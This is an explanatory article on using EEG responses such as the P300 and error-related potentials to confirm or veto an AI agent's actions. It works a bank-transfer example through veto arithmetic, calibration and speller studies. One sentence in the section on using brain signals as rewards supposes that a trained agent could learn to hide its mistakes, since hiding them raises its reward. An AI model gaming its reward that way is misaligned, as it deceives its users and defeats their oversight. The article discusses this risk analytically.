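# Brain signals as a check on human intent before an AI system acts

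## What a brain signal can tell a machine about a command

The human brain responds differently when a machine does what its user wanted than when it does something else. It also responds more strongly to an item that a person is waiting for than to the items around it. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to use these differences to check commands, so that a machine acts only on what its user meant. The running example here is a bank transfer. A person tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf, to send 2,000 euros to a landlord. Before sending the money, the agent shows the payment on the screen, and a second program analyses the person's brain response to it. The agent sends the money if the response is consistent with wanting this payment, and otherwise stops or asks the person.

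For most people, an "Are you sure?" button does the same job as a brain signal. The brain signal is useful when the user cannot press a button, or when designers want a check that requires no extra step from the user. People who cannot move may depend on a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device or program, and these interfaces often misread their users. Adding a "backspace" command is of limited help because, as *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* points out, the interface can misread that command too. A second signal that arises without effort and does not pass through the same channel would avoid this problem.

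### From electrodes to a label

Most of the experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. EEG needs no surgery, but the signal is weak, it locates activity only roughly, and muscle movements and nearby electrical equipment contaminate it. Intracranial recording, which uses electrodes on or in the brain, gives a cleaner signal but requires surgery, which carries risks of infection and bleeding. The contact between electrode and tissue can also degrade over the years as the brain reacts to the implant.

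*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes five stages between brain and device. The interface records the signal, filters out noise, extracts a few informative features, translates them into a command, and carries out the command and shows the user the result. A trained program called the decoder does the translation, turning a stretch of brain signal into a label and a score. For the bank transfer, the label might be "error" or "no error", and the score might rise as the signal looks more like an error.

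A decoder learns from labelled examples, which experimenters create by telling people what to aim for and deliberately making the machine go wrong some of the time. A typical decoder of error responses takes the EEG from a few electrodes over the front and centre of the head, keeps the frequencies below 10 or 20 cycles per second, selects the stretch from about 200 to 600 milliseconds after the machine's move, and computes a weighted sum of the voltages in it. If the sum passes a threshold, the decoder labels the signal "error". It sorts new signals by their similarity to the labelled examples and does not detect what the person wants. Because brain signals drift, a decoder that worked in the morning may need new examples later.

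### Three responses that could serve as a check

An evoked response is a change in brain activity time-locked to an event, such as a flash or a machine's move. The best known is the P300, a positive deflection in the EEG that follows a rare, surprising or task-relevant event. *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection* places it about 300 to 600 milliseconds after the event, mainly over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. Laboratories usually produce it with an "oddball" task, in which a person watches a stream of frequent, unimportant stimuli and an occasional important one, which produces a larger wave. According to the most influential account, the wave appears when the brain updates its model of the surroundings after a mismatch, but *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* says that nobody yet clearly understands how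 and why it occurs. Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi (2010) explain in *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* that interfaces normally repeat their stimuli because the P300 is very difficult to detect in a single trial. A banking interface based on this principle would flash the names of several payees in turn, more than once, and look for the name whose flashes produced the wave.

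The error-related potential (ErrP) is a brain response that follows when a person perceives an error, their own or a machine's. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work on it. When a brain-computer interface misreads its user, the ErrP can be seen by subtracting the average response to correct moves from the average response to wrong ones. The difference has a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the feedback, a larger negative one at about 250, and a larger positive one at about 320. Decoders typically classify a single response correctly about 80% of the time. The rarity of errors explains only part of the ErrP, since it still appeared, though with lower amplitude, in experiments where 40% or 50% of the machine's moves were wrong.

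The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* reports that people also produce the ErrP when they only watch an external system operate. That makes it the natural candidate for supervising an AI agent. However, Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response tends to be smaller when people monitor a device than when they control it, and someone who has handed a payment to an agent is monitoring that agent.

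Unlike the P300 and the ErrP, which follow an event, the anticipation signal comes before one. Researchers call it stimulus-preceding negativity, a slow negative shift in the EEG while a person waits for an event they expect. It is of interest in gaze control, where a computer has to distinguish a look that means "open this" from a look that means nothing, known as the Midas touch problem. Shishkin, Nuzhdin and colleagues (2016), in *EEG Negativity in Fixations Used for Gaze-Based Control*, found a slow negative wave when people used their gaze to make moves in a game, which was weak or absent when they were only looking around. They could not establish that it was the textbook anticipation signal, because it shifted towards one side of the head depending on where the person looked. Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation Before Action*, interpret the signal as a mark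 of uncertainty about what will come next rather than of an intention to act. However, that interpretation rests on an ordering of conditions that fits poorly with their own regression coefficients. Decoders can use the wave to tell the two kinds of look apart better than chance, but what it measures remains unsettled.

### Attention, selection, intention, consent

"The user's brain confirmed the payment" could mean four rather different things.

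Attention means that something on the screen, such as the landlord's name, has caught the person's notice. Selection means that the person has picked that name from others. Intention means that the person wants the action to happen, such as sending this money to this payee now. Informed consent requires more than intention. *Identifying Thematics in a Brain-Computer Interface Research* lists its usual components: the person can understand the information disclosed, has the capacity to make a reasonable decision based on it, and decides voluntarily, without coercion or influence.

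A person can look at or select something without intending to act on it, and can intend an action without giving informed consent. Someone may stare at the "Send" button because the amount above it looks odd, or pick the landlord from a list only to check the account number. A person fooled by a forged invoice intends to pay it, but has not given informed consent because they don't know it is forged. There is no reason to expect their brain response to differ from the response to a genuine invoice.

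An evoked response is direct evidence of only the first of the four, attention. *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes the P300 as a response that appears when a person attends to rare or surprising stimuli that matter for the task. A system can treat this attention as a selection only if the user has agreed that attending to an item means choosing it. In a spelling interface, for example, the user knows that they choose a letter by attending to it. Without such an agreement, a P300 to a name in a list of payees might mean that the person wants to pay that payee, or only that they didn't expect to see the name.

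The ErrP is more closely related to intention, but it only arises when an outcome does not match what the person expected. Expectation and intention usually agree, but a payment that leaves from the savings account instead of the current account could surprise a user who has no objection to it. A larger difficulty is that users of AI agents often do not notice errors, and *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* describes the response as present when the user is aware of erroneous behaviour. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that did not show. Participants were often highly confident while they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. If the agent gets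 one digit of the landlord's account number wrong and the user does not notice, even a perfect decoder has no error response to detect.

The ErrP is a poor sign of consent because it is automatic and involuntary. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as an advantage, since it lets a robot learn from a person without interrupting the task. But a person must be able to refuse consent, and no one can choose whether to produce an ErrP.

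Even a deliberate "yes" through a brain interface may not be enough when the stakes are high. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* (Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2022) cites Bernat, who writes on medical decisions in locked-in syndrome. In his view, yes-or-no answers do not allow full decision-making about matters such as ending life support, which needs detailed and repeated exchange. *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* also doubts that even the most sophisticated interface could by itself demonstrate a person's ability to make an informed decision of that kind. Chandler and colleagues also warn that people whose choices are hard for others to learn still have choices, and that suspicion of the technology should not become a reason to ignore those choices. A rent payment does not need to meet the standard for a decision about life support, but it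 does need something beyond the evoked response, such as a plain display of the payee and amount that the user has read.

### Veto and confirmation

Designers can connect a decoder to a command in two ways. Under a veto check, the payment proceeds unless the decoder detects a signal of disagreement, usually an ErrP. Under a confirmation check, the system holds the payment until the decoder detects a signal of agreement, for instance a P300 to the right payee. When the signal is strong and the decoder is good, the user will hardly notice which check is in use.

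The difference appears when the signal is weak or missing, and there are many ways for that to happen. An electrode loses contact, or the user is tired and thinking about something else; both the P300 and the ErrP vary with attention. Chen and colleagues put the share of users who never achieve reliable control of a BCI, despite extensive training, at 15% to 30%. Under a veto check, a missing signal counts as no objection, so the money goes, and nobody learns that the check had stopped working. Under a confirmation check the same missing signal counts as no agreement. The money stays where it is, and so does every other payment that the person wanted to make. (An attacker faces the same asymmetry: defeating a veto means suppressing a response, defeating a confirmation means forging one.)

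Confirmation is therefore the safer default for a high-stakes action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, provided that the user has another way to make the payment when the signal fails. A veto suits a long run of small actions, such as typing the letters of a message, because waiting for a signal before each one would make the interface too slow to use.

The two designs also call for different measures of error. For a veto, these are the hit rate (the share of wrong commands it catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right commands it stops or reverses). For a confirmation check, they are the false-accept rate (the share of unintended commands it lets through) and the share of wanted commands it fails to confirm. False accepts are dangerous, while failures to confirm are tiresome for the user.

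Either design can ask the user a question instead of settling on a flat yes or no. Chen and colleagues want agents to say how confident they are and to seek clarification when the input is ambiguous. In the bank example, a detected error response would then bring up a question ("Send 2,000 euros to this account?") instead of cancelling the payment. This would make the decoder's mistakes less serious, but it would bring back some of the clicking that the brain signal was meant to save.

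### Before selection, before execution, or afterwards

A check can act at three moments, and Chandler and colleagues, who write about speech decoded from the brain, recommend a safeguard for each.

Before selection, a control can let the user switch the interface on and off, so that stray brain activity does not become a command. One such control is the "brain-switch", a distinct brain signal that the user produces to open or close the channel. Chandler and colleagues doubt that a switch is enough, because people often do not plan exactly what they will say, and predictive software adds words that the speaker did not choose. The same worry applies to an agent that fills in a payment date and reference number its user never mentioned. A system could also try to act on an anticipation signal at this stage. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) identifies the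 risk that an AI layer between brain and device could start an action from neural patterns before the user has consciously committed to it.

The system can play back what it is about to do between selection and execution, then wait for a response. The check on the bank transfer belongs here. Chandler and colleagues have in mind a deliberate approval, but a decoder can also look for an involuntary response to the playback. Spelling interfaces do something similar when they display the chosen letter and cancel it on detecting an ErrP. An evoked response is locked to an event, so the payment details have to appear all at once, at a known moment. If they scroll slowly into view, the user may notice the wrong amount at any point, and the decoder will be examining the wrong stretch of signal. The system also has to hold each command for several hundred milliseconds while the response unfolds.

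After execution, the person reacts to what the machine has done, which may reveal errors that a preview did not. A check at this stage is useful only to the extent that the action can be reversed. The machine can move a cursor back, but it may not be able to reverse a completed transfer.

### The arithmetic of a veto

How much a veto helps depends on the decoder, and at least as much on how often commands are wrong in the first place. Let *p* be the share of commands that are wrong, *t* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Wrong commands that run anyway make up *p*(1 − *t*) of the total, and right commands that run make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). So:

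wrong share of executed commands = *p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The stops consist of wrong commands caught, *pt*, and right commands stopped by mistake, (1 − *p*)*f*. So:

share of stops that are mistaken = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*]

Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments, 1% of which are wrong, and the veto has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

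| | Executed | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Right payments | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,430 | 570 | 10,000 |

The share of executed payments that are wrong drops from 1% to about 0.27%, but 495 of the 570 stops, or 87%, block payments that the user wanted. This happens because the base rate, the frequency of wrong commands before any check, is low. There are 99 right payments for every wrong one, so stopping 5% of the right payments produces more stops than stopping 75% of the wrong ones.

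The method's early successes came at a very different base rate of errors. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a cursor that two people moved by motor imagery, which means they imagined movements and a decoder read commands from their brains' motor rhythms. The interface got about 30% of the commands wrong. An ErrP decoder with 80% accuracy cut that to less than 9% by sending the cursor back whenever it detected an error. Assuming 80% accuracy on both right and wrong moves, the first formula gives an error rate of 9.7%, close to the reported result, and the second gives 37% as the share of stops that were mistaken. If the same decoder checked payments of which 1% were wrong, 96% of its stops would be mistaken.

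A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a veto. If 1% of commands are wrong, a program that never objects is right 99% of the time. The figure can also hide an imbalance. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that decoders often do better on correct trials than on errors, partly because training sessions contain few errors. In one study with touch signals, the rates were about 70% for correct trials and 50% for errors.

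The 495 needless stops in the table amount to 6.6 for each wrong payment caught, so the veto is worth using if a wrong payment does more than 6.6 times the harm of a needless stop. A wrong payment of 2,000 euros easily meets that condition, since a needless stop takes only a few seconds of re-reading. A mistyped letter may not, and Chavarriaga and colleagues mention people who had good ErrP decoding but still preferred their speller without the correction because they saw no benefit in it. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would usually lower the hit rate too. Even if the hit rate stayed at 75%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.76% before half of the stops were justified.

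The score behind each label also needs to be calibrated, meaning that the decoder's stated confidence should match how often it is right. If a decoder gives each of 100 payments a 90% probability of error, about 90 of them should be wrong. If only 60 are, the decoder is overconfident. A decoder that is well calibrated in the laboratory can become overconfident in use simply because errors are rarer there. Training sessions often contain around 20% errors, and at that rate a score of 90% means that the recorded signal is 36 times as likely after an error as after a correct move. If only 1% of real payments are wrong, the same signal implies a probability of error of about 27%, so an agent that cancels payments with a score of 90% would be wrong nearly three times out of four. This calculation assumes that the brain responds the same way in both settings, which is not quite true, since rarer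 errors tend to produce larger responses.

Researchers also use "calibration" to mean setting a threshold on held-out data, which are recordings not used to train the decoder. Shishkin and colleagues set their threshold this way, aiming to reject 90% of the looks that people had not meant as commands. On new data, the average rejection rate was between 86% and 91%, depending on the decoder and its training set. Rates for individual participants ranged from 70% to 100%.

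## Vetoing a robot's command with the brain's error response

The veto began as a remedy for brain-controlled robots that often misread their users' commands. In 2005, Ferrez and Millán proposed a pause between recognising a command and carrying it out in *You Are Wrong!*. Suppose a user wants a mobile robot to turn left. The interface decodes a command from the EEG and shows it on a screen while the robot continues its current action. A second decoder examines the EEG that follows. If it finds an ErrP, the interface drops the command. Otherwise, it sends the command to the robot. An older method required the user to produce each command in two opposite trials and accepted it only if both succeeded. That greatly reduced errors, but it took much more mental effort and slowed communication.

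Dropping a command is not always safe. In this design, the robot then continues with its previous command. If it is heading for a staircase and the user tells it to stop, a false alarm would cancel the stop command and keep the robot moving. Dropping the bank transfer is safer because the money stays in the account.

### Why the first users pressed keys

The scheme depends on the brain responding to a machine's mistake when the person has made none. Most earlier studies had looked at people's own mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key in a hurry. Ferrez and Millán simulated a robot crossing a room by having three volunteers fill a progress bar on the left or right of a screen. The volunteers pressed a left or right key for each step, and the computer moved the wrong bar 20% of the time.

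The experimenters had users press keys so that the cause of each error would be clear. In a real BCI, a wrong move can come from the decoder or from the user, who may have lost concentration or imagined the wrong movement. With a key press, the experimenters knew what the user had asked for, so every wrong move was the interface's error. But pressing a key is easy and leaves the user free to watch the result, which may not be true of concentrating on a mental command.

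The volunteers did produce an error response. In recording sessions not used to train it, a decoder working from single responses correctly identified 79.9% of the wrong moves and 82.4% of the right ones.

An interface with only two possible commands could also respond to an ErrP by executing the opposite command. Ferrez and Millán calculated the effects of dropping and reversing suspect commands for an interface that gets 80% of commands right. Without any check, such an interface conveys 0.28 bits of information per trial. Dropping the suspect commands would raise this to 0.48, but reversing them would raise it only to 0.32, and for one of the three volunteers reversal would be worse than no check.

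False alarms explain the difference. When the interface drops a correct command, the user has to repeat it, but when it reverses one, the robot does the opposite of what the user wanted. At the average recognition rates, the share of correct moves after reversal is 0.8 × 0.824 + 0.2 × 0.799, or about 82%, which is hardly better than the original 80%. For the volunteer with the weakest decoding, it is 75%. A bank's software has even less reason to correct a suspect payment by itself, since the user might have meant many more than two things.

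### The same five people, three months later

In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction*, Ferrez and Millán (2008) ran a more thorough version with five healthy volunteers. Each volunteer used two keys to move a cursor along a row of 20 positions towards a target at most three steps away. The computer waited one second after each key press so that muscle activity would not contaminate the EEG. It then moved the cursor, again in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The volunteers did ten three-minute sessions on each of two days, about three months apart.

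The error response had the three peaks described in the previous section, between about 200 and 320 milliseconds after the cursor moved, followed by a broader negative peak at about 450 milliseconds. All four were centred over the front and middle of the head, along the midline. Software that estimates the source of a scalp signal placed the activity mainly in the anterior cingulate cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, two regions involved in processing errors. These locations are estimates, because many patterns of activity inside the brain can produce the same voltages on the scalp.

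The decoder used only two of the 64 electrodes, both on the midline. From each it took 32 voltage readings covering the period from 150 to 650 milliseconds after the cursor moved. It compared these 64 numbers with a few typical patterns for "error" and "correct", and calculated the probability of each label. Ferrez and Millán trained it on the first day's recordings and tested it on the second day's, made three months later. It classified 83.5% of the right moves and 79.2% of the wrong ones correctly. Training and testing within a single day gave rates just above 82%, so the three-month gap had little effect.

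Eye movements could have produced a similar result. If the volunteers kept their eyes on the target, for example, they might have looked away only when the cursor went the wrong way, and the decoder could have learned to detect that glance. Ferrez and Millán therefore compared trials with targets on the left and on the right. The response varied little with the target's side but a lot with whether the move was correct, which they concluded "probably" rules out eye movements. The peaks' positions on the scalp also didn't match blinks, which would show up most strongly at the forehead.

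### What gets past the veto

The veto formula from the previous section shows what these rates would mean for a robot. If 20% of commands are wrong, 1,000 commands include 200 wrong ones, of which the decoder catches 158 and misses 42. Of the 800 right commands, it passes 668 and blocks 132. The robot therefore executes 710 commands, about 5.9% of them wrong. The interface blocks the other 290 (29%), about 45% of which were right.

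Showing each command before executing it also takes time. Ferrez and Millán (2007), in *Error-related EEG potentials in brain-computer interfaces*, warn that the extra display gives the user more to process and may slow the interaction considerably. The decoder needs EEG from up to 650 milliseconds after the display, so the command has to wait at least that long. Suppose a command takes 2 seconds to give and the check adds 0.65 seconds. Because the user has to repeat blocked commands, executing 100 commands takes 141 attempts and 373 seconds, compared with 200 seconds without the check. The gain in bits per trial doesn't include this delay because it measures information per command, not per second.

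Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong move does. If a cursor moves left or right, one step back corrects a wrong step. Without the veto, 1,000 commands bring the cursor 600 steps closer to its targets (800 right steps minus 200 wrong ones). With the veto, they bring it 626 steps closer but take about a third longer, so the user would arrive later despite making far fewer wrong moves. The veto makes more sense for actions that can't be undone. With payments, it would let 42 wrong ones through instead of 200, and an extra 0.65 seconds hardly matters when paying rent.

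Filtering out wrong responses may also have a benefit for beginners that isn't included in this arithmetic. Ferrez argues in the same 2007 doctoral thesis that it makes new users more confident in the interface and helps them master it sooner.

### Commands from imagined movements

The experiments with keys did not show whether people would still respond to the machine's errors while concentrating on a mental command. Ferrez and Millán tested this in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interaction* with six volunteers who had never used a BCI. Most imagined moving their left hand to send the cursor left and their right foot to send it right. The cursor moved about every 2 seconds, so the researchers could read the command from the EEG before each move and detect an error from the EEG after it.

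The error response still appeared, but its peaks came 20 to 40 milliseconds later than in the five-person study. The decoder recognised 81.8% of right moves and 76.2% of wrong ones. Across individual volunteers, the share of wrong moves it recognised ranged from 70.7% to 84.3%.

| How people gave commands | People | Right moves recognised | Wrong moves recognised | Wrong share of executed commands* | Share of commands blocked* |
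|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, progress bars | 3 | 82.4% | 79.9% | 5.7% | 30% |
| Keys, cursor | 5 | 83.5% | 79.2% | 5.9% | 29% |
| Imagined movements, cursor | 6 | 81.8% | 76.2% | 6.8% | 30% |

*Calculated with the veto formula, assuming that 20% of commands are wrong.

However, the volunteers were not steering the cursor. It moved towards the target 80% of the time regardless of what they imagined, because a decoder working with beginners might have moved it at random or always to the same side. Ferrez and Millán later decoded the imagined movements from the recordings with 73.1% accuracy. The formula predicts that adding the veto to an interface with that accuracy would block 34% of commands and reduce the share of executed commands that were wrong from 27% to just under 10%.

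In the cursor experiment from the previous section, the two participants did steer the cursor themselves, and the result was close to this prediction. But that experiment tested undoing a command rather than holding it before execution, and two people are too few to show how much the benefit varies between users.

### When the moment of the error is unknown

In all of these experiments, the cursor or bar moved at a recorded moment, so the decoder could use that time to locate the response in the EEG. A robot arm in continuous motion can go wrong at any time, so a decoder has to search the EEG without a marker of when the error happened. Researchers call this asynchronous decoding.

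Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, tested such a decoder with 15 people. Each person guided a robot arm to one of two targets by moving their right hand on a table, where a sensor tracked it. In 30% of trials, the computer cut off the person's control at a random point, and the arm stopped and rose 5 centimetres. If the decoder then detected an ErrP, the arm came back down and the person could finish the movement.

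The decoder analyzed a 450-millisecond window of EEG that moved forward in 18-millisecond steps. It reported an ErrP when the probability of error exceeded a threshold in two windows in a row. To set each person's threshold, the researchers tried 41 values on that person's calibration trials and chose the one that maximized the share of error trials detected multiplied by the share of correct trials without a false alarm.

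In the live test, the decoder detected 70.0% of the errors, and 86.8% of the correct trials passed without a false alarm. But a correct trial lasted only about 2 seconds, so if false alarms arrive at a steady rate, the remaining 13.2% comes to about four false alarms per minute of correct movement. The participants never noticed them because Lopes-Dias and colleagues counted the false alarms but did not let them interrupt the arm. It is unclear how people would react to an arm that stops for no reason every 15 seconds or so, and their annoyance might change the EEG.

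The 70% is also somewhat generous, because the live test counted any detection between the error and the end of the trial, while calibration required one within 1.5 seconds of the error. This gave the decoder several more seconds to succeed by chance, though it probably made little difference, since every participant's detections clustered mainly within a second of the error. A bigger limitation for supervising AI agents is that the arm's failure was sudden and obvious. When an agent drifts from its instructions over an hour, there is no sudden error to react to, and its user might not produce a distinct brain response at all.

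### Decoders for new users

The five-person study showed that a decoder can still work for the same people after three months. A decoder that worked for new users would be more convenient, because they wouldn't have to sit through a calibration session full of deliberate mistakes first.

In *A Generic Transferable EEG Decoder for Online Detection of Error Potential*, Bhattacharyya, Konar and colleagues (2017) trained a decoder on recordings from 16 people and tested it on recordings from 10 others. The recordings came from a public competition and captured people's brain responses after a spelling interface displayed the letter it had chosen. The test simulated online use by playing back the recordings as if they were arriving live. The decoder labelled 73.97% of the trials correctly.

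That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 3,400 test trials, 2,411 followed a correct letter, so a program that labelled every trial "no error" would have scored 70.9%. A fairer measure is the area under the curve, the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen error trial a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%, this decoder reached 73.18%, and the winning entry in the competition reached about 84.6%. The decoder had clearly learned something that carries over from one person to another, but its result is much weaker evidence for a universal veto than the accuracy figure suggests.

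Some of that success may come from information other than brain signals. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave their decoder the session number as well as the EEG, and the winning entry also used data about the recording. If some sessions had more errors than others, a decoder could improve its score by learning which ones, but this wouldn't help a bank customer, whose day doesn't follow an experiment's schedule.

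*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) proposes a test that would help here, which compares predictions that use the person's actual EEG with predictions that use randomly mismatched EEG. If the mismatched signals do just as well, the improvement did not come from what the person's brain was doing at that moment. The preprint also measures how much the EEG improves or worsens each prediction, and points out that an average improvement does not justify using the EEG every time. A payment agent, for example, might ignore the decoder when the user has just confirmed the amount aloud, but consult it after guessing between two landlords with similar names.

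### Wrong goal or wrong method

A veto indicates that something may be wrong, but not whether the agent picked the wrong payee or merely paid from an account the user would rather not touch. In September 2026, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) announced Neural Value Alignment, a system designed to distinguish these cases. KAIST researchers developed it with Microsoft Research Asia, and the work appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026.

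A robot that only watches what people do can misjudge both what they want and how they want it done, because the same action can serve different goals and the same goal allows different actions. Someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone else, and a thirsty person might reach for the cup or for a bottle.

The system relies on two kinds of prediction error, a term for the gap between what a person expected and what happened. Both come from reinforcement learning, the theory of how people, animals and programs learn from rewards. In their textbook form, they are:

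reward prediction error = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

state prediction error = 1 − *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

In the first formula, *V*(*s*) is the reward the person expected from situation *s*, *r* is the reward just received, and *V*(*s*′) is the reward they now expect from the new situation *s*′. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The result is negative when things turn out worse than expected and positive when they turn out better. In the second formula, *T* is the probability the person assigned to reaching *s*′ after action *a*. If they thought the step 90% likely, the state prediction error is 0.1, and if they thought it 5% likely, the error is 0.95. This error measures how surprising the step was, whether or not it was welcome.

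Neural Value Alignment treats a reward prediction error as a sign that the AI has misunderstood the goal, and a state prediction error as a sign that the goal is right but the method is not what the person expected. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants water. The robot has the wrong goal if it brings coffee, but the right goal and an unexpected method if it fills a glass from the kitchen tap, ignoring the bottle beside the owner. The system responds to a reward prediction error by reconsidering what the person wanted, and to a state prediction error by keeping the goal and changing its method.

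The researchers tested only part of this with people. They recorded EEG from people watching an AI carry out tasks and found distinct patterns when the AI had the wrong goal, when it had the right goal but used an unexpected method, and when both errors occurred together. They trained a deep-learning decoder to tell these responses apart. The adaptation took place in simulation. When a simulated person's goal suddenly changed, a model that used both signals adapted faster than models that used only one of them or only the person's behaviour. The method also adapted faster than existing approaches when some of the brain feedback was missing. As New Atlas points out, nobody has shown a robot operating freely around the house while continuously reading a person's EEG and correcting itself.

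KAIST's announcement gives no recognition rates or number of participants, so readers can't estimate how many errors the system would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm. Even those two rates would not be enough to judge the decoder, because it has to choose between four labels (no error, wrong goal, wrong method, both) and each confusion has different consequences. If it mistakes an objection to the method for an objection to the goal, an agent that had the right landlord might look for a different one.

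The second signal could also be misread. If the agent finds a way to pay the rent without the usual fee, the user may be surprised and pleased. A decoder that detects only a state prediction error would make the agent return to the old method. For a payment, it would be safer for the agent to stop on either response and use the difference only to choose a question, such as "Is this the wrong person?" or "Would you rather pay from another account?"

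### Stopping one action or training an agent

A veto uses a response once, to decide the fate of one command. Researchers have also used the ErrP as a reward, so that an agent gradually learns to behave in ways that produce fewer error responses. In the 2025 work on reinforcement learning from implicit human feedback, a decoder trained beforehand converts a person's EEG into a score, which becomes part of the reward for the learning robot. A simple version subtracts a penalty from the ordinary reward for the task:

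total reward = task reward − *w* × probability of an error response

The weight *w* determines how much the brain signal counts. The signal is useful when the task gives little feedback, for instance when a robot receives a reward only after completing a long sequence of movements and nothing else indicates which of them were good.

An unreliable decoder is much less of a problem for learning than for a veto. At the rates from the five-person study, the decoder would detect an error about eight times on average in ten repetitions of a wrong move, and fewer than two times in ten repetitions of a right one. Any single label might be wrong, but over many repetitions the agent can tell which move the person dislikes. A veto on a money transfer depends on a single response, and the money is lost if the decoder misses it.

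However, the agent has to make mistakes in order to learn from them. Mistakes are acceptable in a simulator or with a robot that stacks blocks, but not with payments, unless the agent learns from previews that show the user the proposed transfer before any money moves. A designer could use the user's error response to a preview both to hold the payment and to adjust what the agent proposes next time.

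Repetition also doesn't correct systematic errors. If an efficient but unfamiliar method always startles the user, the agent will learn to avoid it. If the user never notices a wrong digit in an account number, the agent is never penalized for it. A veto would miss that error too, but the harm would be limited to that payment. A trained agent could do more harm by learning to hide its mistakes, because hiding them raises its reward as much as avoiding them does.

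Researchers can also train a model to predict the brain response from what the person sees, and use the predictions as rewards. Nobody then has to wear electrodes while the agent works, which makes the method far more practical. But it no longer measures the user's own reaction, which is what made the signal attractive as a check on intent. The prediction reflects how the people in the training data tended to react to similar scenes, and the person whose money the agent is about to send may want something else.

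## Choosing by evoked response: the P300 speller

The P300 speller, which Farwell and Donchin introduced in 1988, lets people type without moving. It shows a grid of letters, digits and symbols, usually with six rows and six columns, and flashes the rows and columns one at a time in random order. The user attends to one character, for instance by counting its flashes. In each round of 12 flashes, that character lights up twice, once with its row and once with its column, and those two flashes tend to evoke a P300.

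After each flash, the decoder scores how closely the EEG resembles the responses to attended flashes. The speller adds up the scores for each row and each column over several rounds, then types the character where the row and column with the highest totals cross.

The rounds are necessary because a single score is mostly noise. Suppose attended flashes score 1 on average and unattended ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. After nine rounds, the attended item has a total of about 9, while the standard deviation of each total has grown only to 3, the square root of nine.

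### How repeated flashes build up a probability

*Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models* (Chandravadia, Pendekanti et al., 2025) describes the usual way of turning scores into probabilities. Each item starts with a prior probability. After every flash, the program multiplies each item's probability by how likely the score would be if the user were attending to that item, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

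A small version of the banking interface shows how this works. It flashes four payees' names one at a time, and all four start at 25%. With the averages above, the calculation reduces to:

probability of a name = *e*^*S* / (sum of *e*^*S* over all the names)

Here *S* is the name's total score so far. The user is attending to the landlord's name, and the invented scores add up as follows.

| After round | Landlord | Electricity company | Sister | Gym |
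|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (33%) | 0.3 (18%) | 1.1 (40%) | −0.4 (9%) |
| 2 | 2.3 (64%) | 0.1 (7%) | 1.2 (21%) | 0.1 (7%) |
| 3 | 3.1 (83%) | 0.5 (6%) | 0.7 (8%) | −0.2 (3%) |
| 4 | 4.8 (96%) | 0.4 (1%) | 1.0 (2%) | 0.0 (1%) |

An interface that stopped after one round would pay the sister. The simplest stopping rule sets a fixed number of rounds. Chandravadia and colleagues instead used a dynamic rule that stops as soon as one item passes 95%. In the example that happens after round 4, whereas a threshold of 80% would stop after round 3. Reaching 99% would take one or two more rounds on average. At the speed used in their study, one flash every 125 milliseconds, a round of four names takes half a second, so the extra rounds would add between half a second and a second on average. A round of the full grid takes 1.5 seconds. When Chandravadia and colleagues applied the rule to recordings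 from ten healthy people, the standard row-and-column speller reached 98% accuracy at 13.5 characters per minute.

Their rule also allows at most ten rounds, after which the program selects the leading item even if it hasn't passed 95%. The threshold therefore lets the speller stop early but doesn't prevent it from acting on a weaker result. The speller in *Adaptive P300-Based Brain-Computer Interface for Attention Training* likewise takes the most probable row and column even if the probability is below 50%. That is reasonable for choosing letters, but a payment interface should send nothing if no option passes the threshold within the allowed rounds.

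### What the 96% takes for granted

The first assumption is the prior. Chandravadia and colleagues set each character's starting probability using a language model that accounts for, for instance, how often "R" follows "CA". A bank could do the same with past payments. Suppose it is the first of the month and the interface gives the landlord a prior of 90%. After round 1 of the example, the landlord's probability would already be 93%, even though the sister's name had the higher score. Most of that confidence comes from the user's habits. To verify a particular payment, the program should start with equal priors, or at least report the evidence from the brain separately.

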